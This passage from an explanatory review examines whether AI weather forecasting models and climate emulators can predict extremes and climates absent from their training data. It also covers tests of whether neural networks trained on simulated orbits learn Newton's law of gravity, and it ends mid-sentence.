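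The researchers also compared HRES and the adapted GraphCast using only cases in which both predicted a record, whether or not a record occurred. HRES again had smaller errors. Selecting cases this way avoids the dilemma, but it excludes every false alarm that HRES alone raised, the kind of mistake the dilemma can hide.

HRES's advantage was largest at short lead times, which may be the best evidence that the AI models have a real problem with extrapolation. A model trained to predict the average makes less extreme forecasts when the outcome is more uncertain, and next week's weather is much more uncertain than tomorrow's. If this were the whole explanation for HRES's advantage, we would expect the gap to widen with lead time, but it narrowed.

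### Scoring the information in a forecast

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, using a different score. Their score measures how much information a forecast gives about the chance of an extreme, even if the forecast is always too low.

The method first turns each single-number forecast into a set of probabilities, based on what happened when the model made similar forecasts. The only restriction is that a higher forecast can't lead to lower probabilities of high values. Anna forecast 34.8 degrees every day and Boris forecast 42, so both forecasts become a 90 per cent chance of 34 degrees and a 10 per cent chance of 42. They get equal scores because they contain equal information.

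The method then scores the probabilities above a threshold t, such as the old record:

score = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome was z or less and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The average includes days without a record, when any probability assigned to outcomes above the threshold makes the score worse, so false alarms count against a model.

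GraphCast beat HRES on this score in 2020 for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time tested, and FuXi also did well. The comparison used ERA5 as the truth and a coarse grid, which may have removed some of HRES's fine detail. The results were broadly similar when Biegert and colleagues used ECMWF's operational data instead of ERA5.

In a parallel study of 2022, all the models were started from the same data and checked against the same data. HRES did best when only days with records were counted. On the new score, it was still best at short lead times but not consistently ahead at longer ones. The study attributes most of this change in ranking to calibration: the AI models' forecasts were systematically too mild, but they still tended to be higher before higher outcomes. This is consistent with overly mild forecasts explaining much of the gap between the AI models and HRES at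 long lead times and less of it at short ones.

A forecaster could not have used these probabilities at the time, because Biegert and colleagues worked them out from the same year's outcomes, records included. When they fitted the conversion to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES mostly held for the hottest and coldest 1 per cent of values. But the loss from not knowing the outcomes generally grew as the threshold became more extreme. The conversion is itself a fitted model, and it gives probability only to outcomes that occurred in the data used to fit it. To correct a forecast that is too mild for an unprecedented event, a forecaster would have to assume that the bias continues beyond those data.

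In 2022, most of the AI models' errors on extremes were misses, while most of HRES's were false alarms. Messori and colleagues describe a study of which errors cost more in practice. HRES was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the possible loss, since a false alarm then costs little, while ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, was more valuable where protection is expensive.

### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

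Counting records leaves some doubt about what was in a model's training data. Sun and colleagues removed that doubt for one kind of event by deleting all examples of it from the data. In 2019, Scher and Messori had done something similar with the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that behaves chaotically, like weather. A neural network trained on the whole range of the system's behaviour reproduced it almost perfectly, but when they left part of the range out of the training data, the network did very badly in that part.

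Sun and colleagues studied FourCastNet using tropical cyclones, which are rated by strength from Category 1 to Category 5. The air pressure at a cyclone's centre is a good measure of its strength, and lower pressure means a stronger storm. In ERA5, a central pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and below 970 hPa to Category 5. They made five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each, starting from different random settings. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

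| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the samples, none with a strong cyclone | About the same as Full |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter | Far too weak |
| None in the Western Pacific | Such samples from that region only | Some skill in the Western Pacific |
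| None in the North Atlantic | Such samples from that region only | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

The networks trained without strong cyclones could forecast a storm strengthening for about a day. Once the real storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the forecast storm almost stopped intensifying and barely got below 980 hPa. If the forecast began when the storm was already stronger than that, the networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, which reached Category 5, they forecast a Category 3 storm, and nothing in the forecast indicated a problem.

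The random set shows that having less data did not cause the failure. Average scores would have hidden it, because the networks did about equally well on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. Sun and colleagues warn that climate emulators, which imitate climate simulations, might misjudge extremes for the same reason.

The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones still had many examples of pressure below 988 hPa from storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help. Heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, whereas contrasts between warm and cold air drive storms at higher latitudes. In the tropics, wind rises sharply as pressure falls, but at higher latitudes low pressure often comes with fairly light wind.

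One might think that FourCastNet failed because it had not learned the physics of a cyclone. Sun and colleagues checked this with a relation that holds approximately in real cyclones, above the layer of air nearest the surface:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the speed of the circling wind, g is gravity, and f measures the effect of the earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward push on the circling air. Storms in ERA5 satisfy this relation, but FourCastNet's storms did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not its training data had included strong cyclones. The version trained on the full data still forecast strong storms fairly well, so good forecasts of familiar kinds of storm are weak evidence that a network has learned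 the law behind them.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet over newer models because training all 25 networks was expensive. They expect other AI models to fail in the same way because those models learn in the same way, but accept that some extremes might be easier to learn from weaker examples.

### Rain that was new to Dubai

In 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the largest amount in the training data for its region. GraphCast and AIFS both forecast it up to eight days ahead. According to Messori and colleagues, Sun and colleagues attribute this to "translocation", in which a model learns from similar events elsewhere in the world. The training data as a whole contained storms that developed in much the same way.

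The cyclone experiment supports this explanation. When Sun and colleagues removed only the Western Pacific's strong cyclones from the training data, the networks did about as well as the fully trained ones on 3 of the 13 Category 5 storms there, and forecast that all 13 would intensify. They could only have learned this from strong cyclones in other oceans. This is better evidence than the Dubai case, where the researchers looked for similar storms after the forecast had succeeded. The result was also surprising, because the data implicitly indicate which part of the world they describe.

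Most of the record values in Zhang and colleagues' test probably appeared elsewhere in the training data, since a record for Siberia in spring would be an ordinary temperature in many other places. The AI models still tended to make such records too mild, so it is not enough for the data to contain a high enough value somewhere. Low pressures outside the tropics also did not help FourCastNet with tropical cyclones. The training examples probably need to share the mechanism that produces the extreme.

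To judge whether an event is out-of-distribution for a global model, we therefore need to look for similar weather anywhere in the record, and compare how it develops as well as how extreme it gets. This is hard to do before the event because it may not be clear which similarities matter.

### Right place, wrong strength

The AI models correctly predicted the place or timing of several unprecedented events, but not their strength. Messori and colleagues describe a cold front in December 2022 that lowered temperatures on the US High Plains by more than 34 degrees in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted its arrival better than physics-based models, which had the front moving too slowly, but the AI models missed its extreme temperature contrasts. Schumacher and colleagues, who studied the event, speculate that the AI models had learned how fast such fronts usually travel.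 If so, past patterns helped them predict the front's typical speed but not its extreme temperature contrasts.

When rainfall in Henan broke China's hourly record in July 2021, the AI model GraphCast located the rain better than the physics-based model HRES but underestimated the total by more. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, which beat local records by up to 5 degrees, HRES had smaller errors at short lead times than the AI models GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, but it did worse on the sharp drop in temperature afterwards.

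The three AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested each give a single forecast. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher quoted in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), calls them an "older generation". Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible future. Because these models don't have to produce a single average forecast, they can include a few extreme outcomes. Zhang and colleagues expected these newer models to have similar trouble with extrapolation, since they learn from the same data.

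*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these newer models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones from 2025. Google DeepMind's FGN forecast the storm's location better than the ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms, and DeepMind's earlier GenCast did so for 78 per cent. On average, FGN assigned about 2.5 times as much probability as the physics-based ensemble to the area immediately around the storm's true position. This score leaves out ensemble members in which the storm never appeared, but FGN also had fewer of those.

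FGN's peak winds were too weak, as were GenCast's, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference data. The weak winds may have more to do with the training data than with extrapolation. Cyclone winds are too weak in ERA5, and the winds in both AI models were closer to ERA5's than to those in the more accurate data used for the last stage of training. Both models kept the usual link between strong wind and low pressure. The rank correlation between wind and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.88 in the reference data, although FGN's training scored each variable and each location separately.

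The 2025 storms came after the models' training data, but Chalumeau and colleagues included storms of Category 1 and above, without selecting for strengths absent from that data. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. FourCastNet predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well when trained without strong cyclones as when trained with them, but it got the storms' strength badly wrong. FGN's success therefore shows that a fitted model can beat a physics-based one on dangerous storms, but it does not show whether an AI ensemble can forecast a strength absent from its training data.

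### Storms withheld from a rainfall generator

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, did test extremes that were absent from training. Their model, StormGen, takes the first hours of rain from a real storm in southeast Texas and generates many ways the storm might continue. It is meant to help engineers plan for floods, for which they need more than the local rainfall record. In Houston, for example, the official estimate of the heaviest 24-hour rain to expect once in a century rose by more than 3 inches after Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

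Hydrologists already extend short records by moving real storms from nearby areas to the place they are studying, a manual form of translocation. This method cannot produce a kind of storm that the whole region has never had. Tsao and colleagues trained StormGen without the 96 storm periods that had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Harvey. They then gave it the opening rain of each withheld storm and generated 32 continuations. For a typical storm, 34.4 per cent of these came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak. This share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe, as it would have if there were a cap on the severity StormGen could generate.

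The Harvey forecast consisted of 64 continuations of a single hour of rain. Over two watersheds in Houston, the middle estimate for the next 24 hours was 268 millimetres, and about one continuation in ten exceeded 460 millimetres. The reference figure was 168 millimetres, so the middle estimate was 60 per cent too high. The AI weather models' estimates are usually too low.

The researchers told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, which is much easier than predicting from a weather map whether a storm will be extreme. StormGen also tends to make storms too long and too wet, which would put some of them past the boundary even if it had learned nothing specific about extremes. And because the boundary depended on duration and peak rainfall together, some withheld storms may have only combined durations and peak rainfalls that appeared separately in the training data. The test is still evidence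 that a fitted model can generate storms outside its training range. Tsao and colleagues say the storms need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate how often such rain will fall.

### Combining physics with AI

Since AI models are often better at predicting a storm's location and physics-based models at predicting its strength, forecasters can combine them. Messori and colleagues report that such hybrids brought some of the largest and most consistent improvements in their review. For the floods in North China in July 2023, researchers ran a detailed physics-based model of the region and took the weather at its edges from Pangu-Weather instead of an American physics-based model. This extended useful forecasts of where more than 400 millimetres of rain would fall from 3 days ahead to 8.5. Pangu-Weather supplied the large-scale winds, which resembled past weather, and the regional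 model calculated the extreme rain. However, this is only one event, and hybrids can also lose skill in unusual conditions.

Researchers can also use physics to create examples that the record lacks. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used NeuralGCM, which solves physical equations and corrects the result with a neural network. They searched for small changes to the weather of September 2022 that would turn Hurricane Fiona towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm's central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to it.

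AI models could train on such storms, but the method does not show how likely the storms are. The version of NeuralGCM used in the search was also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, where the strongest winds are, so a network trained on its storms could learn the wrong winds. Erich Fischer, one of Zhang's co-authors, told Tandon that their results were a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Forecasting centres that keep both kinds running can compare their forecasts before a possible record, when an AI model may underestimate the extreme without any sign of the error.

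## Simulating a warmer climate than any on record

Forecasters find out within days whether a weather model predicted a record correctly, but people have to plan reservoirs and sea walls long before anyone can check a simulation of the climate in 2080. Unlike a weather forecast, a climate simulation estimates how common heatwaves or heavy rain will be, rather than when they will come, under given conditions that may have no precedent in the record.

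Physics-based climate models work like physics-based weather models but simulate decades, which is slow. A climate emulator is a fitted model that imitates such a model, or the atmosphere itself, with much less computation. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2*, describe an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. ACE2 takes the sea temperature, sea ice, sunlight and carbon dioxide level as given, and predicts the temperature, humidity and wind in eight layers of air in six-hour steps. The team trained one version on ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that AI weather models also learn from, and another on output from SHiELD, an American physics-based model that they had run with the sea temperatures observed since 1940. ACE2 simulates about 1,500 years a day, compared with about 11 for SHiELD.

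ACE2 was trained only to be accurate over two steps, but simulating 1940 to 2020 takes about 118,000. It still matched the historical record closely, including ten years withheld from training, and ran for 1,000 simulated years without drifting. Watt-Meyer and his co-authors nevertheless did not expect it to handle a doubling of carbon dioxide, because the record contains nothing like that.

### Two causes that rose together

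Carbon dioxide affects the air in two ways. It slowly warms the sea, which warms the air over both sea and land. It also acts on the air directly, most visibly in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, which cools as carbon dioxide increases. In the historical data, the sea warmed while carbon dioxide rose, so a model fitted to those data can easily attribute the effect of one to the other, a problem called confounding.

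A small example shows how much can go wrong. Suppose that in the record the sea warmed by 1 degree for every 100 parts per million (ppm) of added carbon dioxide, and that the air over land warmed by 1.3 degrees. Then every rule of the form

T = (1.3 − b)S + bC

fits perfectly, whatever the value of b. T is the warming over land, S is the warming of the sea, and C is the added carbon dioxide in hundreds of ppm. In the record S always equals C, so b cancels out. Suppose also that the true b is zero, meaning that land responds only to the sea.

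| Warming over land, in degrees | b = 0 (true) | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the record: sea 1 degree warmer, 100 ppm added | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Sea 2 degrees warmer, no added carbon dioxide | 2.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Sea unchanged, 100 ppm added | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The last rule fits the past as well as the true rule does, but it predicts that land will cool if the sea warms on its own. A longer record of the same kind would not help distinguish the two rules.

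Watt-Meyer and colleagues tested the SHiELD-trained ACE2 for this mistake by letting the sea warm as it had in history while holding carbon dioxide at its 1940 level of 307 ppm. The stratosphere correctly stopped cooling. But much of the warming near the surface also disappeared, mostly over land at high latitudes, although the warmer sea and shrinking ice should have been enough to cause it. ACE2 had learned to link carbon dioxide to warming that the sea caused.

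Real data are more informative than the data in the example, because sea temperatures also vary for reasons unrelated to carbon dioxide. During an El Niño, the tropical Pacific warms for several months, and ACE2 reproduces the resulting changes in rainfall well. But El Niño warms only part of the ocean for a short time, so it is poor evidence of what happens when the whole ocean warms.

The two causes, temperature and carbon dioxide, could also diverge in the real world. The review *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate. If people cooled the earth by reflecting sunlight, temperatures would fall while carbon dioxide stayed high. A model that had confused the effects of the two would be least reliable at predicting whether the plan would work.

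### Warming the whole ocean

In a standard test, climate scientists raise the sea temperature everywhere by the same amount and leave carbon dioxide unchanged. Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, ran this test with 2 degrees of warming on three models trained on ERA5. They chose 2 degrees over the more common 4 to stay closer to the training data. Each simulation lasted ten years, and they compared the results with those of AM4, a physics-based model.

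ACE2 and cBottle, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, learn the whole behaviour of the atmosphere from data. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the physical equations for large-scale air motion and uses a neural network for everything else, including clouds, rain and radiation.

| Response to a sea 2 degrees warmer | AM4 (physics) | NeuralGCM (hybrid) | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Warms more than the sea | Warms more than the sea | Warms in some places, cools in others | Little extra warming |
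| Air high above the tropics | Warms much more than the surface | Warms much more than the surface | Warms about as much as the surface | Warms about as much as the surface |
| Heaviest tropical rain, increase per degree | 4.6% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 4.5% |
| Energy balance with space | Loses more energy | Not available | Loses more, but less than AM4 | Gains energy |

The last row matters because a warmer planet should radiate more energy to space, which limits the warming. In cBottle's simulation the planet gained energy instead, so if the sea had been free to respond, it would have kept warming without limit. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of ocean, the simulated planet lost energy, as it should. Unlike uniform warming, patches of warm water resemble El Niño, which was in cBottle's training data.

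Surprisingly, all three models predicted roughly the right increase in average rain, about 3 per cent per degree, including the two that got the temperatures wrong. Zhang and Merlis suggest that the models could learn from everyday weather in the present climate that warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air, and that very moist air rains much more heavily, then apply both relationships to a warmer world. But the agreement is partly luck, because the learned models made two opposing errors. Heavy rain began at too low a humidity for the warmer climate, which added rain, while the moistest air produced too little, which removed some.

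NeuralGCM's equations seem to have helped with temperature. They keep winds and temperatures consistent, and Zhang and Merlis think this is why the model got the extra warming over land and high above the tropics right, although its different training could also have contributed. But NeuralGCM was more fragile than ACE2. Its simulation broke down when the researchers used the same sea temperatures as for ACE2, plus 2 degrees, so they switched to a different set, with which it ran for the full ten years. The table does not include the failed run.

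### NeuralGCM at 4 degrees

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) warns that NeuralGCM is not expected to extrapolate beyond its training data. The model's response to 1 and 2 degrees of ocean warming was broadly consistent with that of a physics-based model, but its response to 4 degrees was very different.

Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) measured this with a newer version in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. In 36-year simulations, the air near the surface warmed by 0.97 degrees per degree of ocean warming when they warmed the ocean by 2 degrees, but by only 0.75 when they warmed it by 4. The first 2 degrees of ocean warming added 1.9 degrees to the air, and the second 2 added only about 1.1. Seven physics-based models averaged 1.05 per degree at 4 degrees of ocean warming. NeuralGCM did better in one-year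 simulations, with 0.89 at 4 degrees, and its increase in rainfall stayed near 4 per cent per degree throughout, compared with 3.4 in the physics-based models.

The equations for air motion did not prevent confounding in NeuralGCM either. Its stratosphere cooled sharply when the sea warmed, even with no change in carbon dioxide. The model has no input for carbon dioxide or ozone, and changes in these gases are the main reasons the real stratosphere has cooled. Chen and colleagues think its neural network learned from ERA5 that a warm surface goes with a cold stratosphere, and then applied this where it did not hold. The false cooling also shifted the southern jet stream towards the equator by 0.64 degrees of latitude per degree of warming, whereas in the physics-based models the jet moved 0.38 degrees towards the pole.

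Leaving carbon dioxide out of the inputs therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a fitted model can then attribute its effects to something else that changed at the same time. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) reports that the first comparison project for AI climate models left it out because of concerns about overfitting, which means learning patterns peculiar to the training data. Henn (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, reports that the project's models simulated the climate since 1979 as well as a conventional model, though some underestimated the rate of warming. Their predictions diverged in tests outside the training data, so their accuracy on the past gave little indication of which to trust in a warmer world.

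### Training on climates that never happened

If the record cannot separate two causes, a physics-based model can produce data that do. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) ran SHiELD with one, two and four times the 1997 carbon dioxide level of 363 ppm. They connected it to a slab ocean, a single well-mixed layer of water that warms and cools as it exchanges heat with the air. At each level they let the climate settle, then trained the emulator on 40 years of output.

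At three times the 1997 level of carbon dioxide, which was not in its training data, ACE2-SOM closely matched SHiELD's averages. Its error in surface temperature was 74 per cent smaller than that of a coarser version of SHiELD that needs less computing power. This is an impressive result for a new climate, but that climate lay between two in the training data.

Next, they abruptly quadrupled the carbon dioxide. The sea should take years to warm, and the lower atmosphere should warm with it. Instead, ACE2-SOM's atmosphere jumped almost immediately towards its eventual climate, gaining heat that had no source. When carbon dioxide rose by 2 per cent a year, the surface matched SHiELD well, but the stratosphere changed in sudden jumps.

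The simulated training data had the same flaw as the historical record. In every example with four times the carbon dioxide, the sea had already warmed fully in response. The data included no climates still in transition, so the emulator could predict well by associating each carbon dioxide level with a single, fully adjusted climate.

Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, therefore broke the link on purpose. They ran nine five-year SHiELD simulations in which the sea warmed steadily by 1 degree a year, while every 30 days the carbon dioxide level changed at random to

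X = 2ⁿX₀

where n is a random number between −2 and 2, and X₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 level. Carbon dioxide could thus be anywhere from a quarter of the 1997 level to 16 times it, whatever the sea temperature. Medical trials deal with confounding in the same way, by assigning treatments at random so that they do not depend on how ill the patients are.

The new emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, trained on 30 years of these simulations, 30 of simulated history and 30 of settled climates. That is less data than either earlier emulator had, but it did much better when the two causes separated:

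- With historical sea temperatures and carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, the version of ACE2 trained on simulated history warmed by only about 0.3 degrees between 1980 and 2020. ACE2S-SHiELD+ followed SHiELD's warming accurately.
- With the sea 4 degrees warmer, the older emulator cooled the land. The new one's typical error around the world was 0.22 degrees.
- After a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the new emulator warmed at the right speed and settled into the right climate over ten years. It also reproduced the fall in reflected sunlight as clouds thinned, although clouds are not among its variables.

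Most of these improvements came from the random simulations rather than the newer network design. Clark and colleagues tested this by training another copy of the newer network on 90 years of simulated history and settled climates, without the random simulations. That copy was better than the old emulators, but it still adjusted too quickly after the quadrupling and had not reached the right climate after ten years.

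They also built in a principle by forcing the emulator to conserve energy. This slowed the false jump somewhat in the copy without random data. It made little difference once the random data were included, because the emulator then approximately conserved energy without being forced to. A conservation law limits the total heat in the atmosphere, but the emulator needed the varied examples in the random data to learn how much heat should come from the sea and where it should go.

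In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the stratosphere suddenly dried out in year 506, and the surface then warmed by 1.6 degrees in about eight years for no physical reason. The emulator also has no inputs for methane or for aerosols, the fine particles that can cool the climate, though these too could vary independently of carbon dioxide. Sea ice follows a fixed yearly cycle in most of the emulator's training data, and the slab ocean has no currents that could change. Each of these factors would need its own set of simulations, and someone would have to think in advance of separating it from the rest.

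### Errors in the physics

The tests of ACE2S-SHiELD+ compare it with SHiELD, because no one has observed a world with four times the carbon dioxide. Beucler and colleagues point out that such tests can show that an emulator reproduces its reference model without showing that it represents the real climate accurately.

Clark and colleagues knowingly passed one of SHiELD's errors to the emulator. SHiELD's atmosphere gains 1.13 watts per square metre that the known sources of heat do not explain. The energy rule they added had to include this unexplained heating, since otherwise the emulator would have departed from the model it was meant to copy. The amount is about the same in every climate they simulated, so it probably has little effect on estimates of the differences between climates. Other errors inherited from SHiELD could be harder to find.

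Like weather models, physics-based climate models use simplified formulas for clouds, and modellers adjust uncertain numbers in them until the simulated climate resembles the observed one. These fitted parts can also fail in new conditions. For the ACE2-SOM experiments, Clark and colleagues needed the latest version of SHiELD's formulas for rising moist air because an earlier version tended to make the model break down when carbon dioxide was high. Modellers notice a breakdown like that, but they might not notice a formula that keeps running and gives the wrong amount of cloud, and any emulator trained on the output would reproduce the error.

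Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, found one such disagreement with the past. They gave physics-based models the observed sea temperatures and compared the simulated warming from 1981 to 2014 with ERA5. The models produced too much warming high above the tropics, a known problem that earlier researchers have linked to the formulas for rising moist air. ACE2 and NeuralGCM, both trained on ERA5, came much closer. The comparison favored them because ERA5 was also the benchmark and most of those years were in their training data, but they also came much closer in the years outside it.

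This complicates the ocean-warming test, in which ACE2 was faulted for warming the same air less than AM4 did. ERA5 does show more warming there than at the surface, so ACE2 was still wrong to show almost no difference. But if AM4 shares the usual bias, part of the gap between the two models is AM4's error. Both kinds of model also missed the drying of the American Southwest that appears in the record.

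A fitted model would be more useful than a physics-based model, or one that only fits the past, if it matched the past better than physics does and still responded sensibly to conditions never observed. Clark and colleagues say it is not yet known whether anyone can build such a model entirely from machine learning. Randomising carbon dioxide works only for copying a simulator, since nobody can run that experiment on the earth.

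Hybrid models calculate some processes from physics and fit others to data. Beucler and colleagues describe one, CliMA, whose designers choose which parts to fit based on what the record covers. They calculate how greenhouse gases absorb heat from physics, because temperature and carbon dioxide are confounded in the observations. For snow, they use a fitted model constrained to conserve water and energy. Snow already lies in many different climates, from mild valleys to polar plains, so the conditions a mountain will face in a warmer century probably exist today somewhere lower down or further south.

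## Whether a neural network trained on orbits learns the law of gravity

Nobody can yet check whether a climate emulator has learned relationships that will hold in a much warmer world. Planetary orbits are easier to study, because physicists know the law that produces them and can simulate as many as they like. Several teams have trained neural networks on simulated orbits and then looked for signs that the networks had learned the law of gravity. The teams disagree about what the networks learned and how to test for it.

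### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse, with the sun at one of its two foci. Astronomers who know a planet's ellipse can predict its position years ahead, but the ellipse of Mars is no help with a falling stone. In 1687 Isaac Newton published a law that covers both:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses follow from this law. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) lists other uses of the law, including cannonball paths, tides and satellite launches.

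Astronomers also used the law of gravity to find a planet. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its predicted path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and used the law to calculate where that planet should be, which he could not have done by fitting a better ellipse to Uranus's orbit. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position.

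Le Verrier later applied the same reasoning to Mercury, whose ellipse turns slightly faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, closer to the sun, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it does not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's motion with general relativity, whose predictions differ slightly from those of Newton's law so close to the sun. The discrepancy in Mercury's motion therefore came from a slight error in the law, rather than from an incomplete list of planets as with Uranus.

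### Accurate orbits and inaccurate forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens (the units of data a transformer reads). Each system had up to ten planets, and the network learned to predict their next positions from earlier ones. Its squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

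The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it further to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they provided the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. A simple method that was given the true positions, velocities and masses did well by copying the forces from the most similar examples.

Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. Positions alone cannot settle this, because a planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass while the force on it does. The training data therefore included two force values from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula matching a set of numbers, to find what law the predictions implied. In five samples of solar systems it found five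 different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which does not contain distance at all, and neither do two of the others. With the simple method's predictions, symbolic regression found Newton's law every time.

Symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers are mostly noise, so the five formulas may only mean that the network's predictions were bad, not that it applied five laws. The researchers also tried an easier version, with just two bodies of similar mass, and got F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least falls with distance, but at the wrong rate.

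Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's positions and 10 of its 450 force values, without saying what the values represented. The models mostly failed to fill in the rest. Language models have improved a great deal since then.

The training data may explain much of the failure. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed a perfect ellipse. Kepler's description therefore fitted the data as well as Newton's law did, and the data contained no deviations like those seen in the orbit of Uranus.

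### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on a planet's mass, position and velocity, so Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test of whether a network's inductive bias, its preference among rules that fit the data equally well, matches the true structure of a problem. Keyon Vafa explained their simplest case to MIT with a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". A network trained on the calls learns to predict which calls can come next. The researchers want to know whether it also keeps track of the pad the frog is on, called the state.

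Suppose the frog starts on the leftmost pad. The calls "right, left, right" and "stay, right" both take it to the second pad. The test, called an inductive bias probe, then works as follows:

1. The researchers give each pad a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. They label 100 sequences of calls according to the pad where each one ends, and fine-tune a copy of the network on them.
3. The copy guesses the labels of new sequences.
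4. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and a fresh copy each time.
5. They check whether sequences that end on the same pad get the same guess, and whether sequences that end on different pads tend to get different ones.

If the network tracks the pad, "right, left, right" and "stay, right" should get the same guess whatever the labels are. If it has only learned to count the "right" calls, it may treat them differently. The two scores are based on

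respecting state = P(same guess | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same guess | different states)

and the researchers rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, because a network that always guesses 0 would respect state perfectly without distinguishing anything.

For orbits, the labels were random combinations of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in similar states.

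The researchers also tested networks trained on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 64-square board. The networks receive only the list of moves, and the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board. The table includes an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

| Network | Top prediction is a legal move | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
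|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, five lily pads | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, five lily pads | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Transformer, Othello | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, Othello, no training on games | – | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Scores were high with two or three lily pads and fell as the number grew. The Othello transformer tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. Before fine-tuning, it had been trained only to predict moves, which did not require knowing the whole board.

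The last row of the table casts doubt on the probe, because the transformer never trained on games scored at least as well as the trained one. Yet training on games clearly helped with real questions about the board. After fine-tuning, the trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more pieces 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained one.

Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better probe scores did better on three such questions. But they report the size of the correlations without the sign, and in their published figures the sign is negative, meaning networks with higher combined scores tended to do worse. Much of this negative correlation is due to a single untrained network, so it doesn't show that high scores are harmful, but it leaves the practical value of the Othello scores uncertain.

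### A network that receives only two positions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argued that the network's design was to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each one as a separate token, like a word. At the start of training, nothing in the network indicates that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu's team tried to recover the coordinates from the trained network's internal numbers for the bins, using a linear readout, which is a weighted sum fitted to match a known quantity. The R² was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. They concluded that the network could not measure distances well enough to calculate a force. But the network predicted positions very accurately, so it may have represented them precisely in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

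Using more bins makes the problem worse. In experiments with simple waves, they found that

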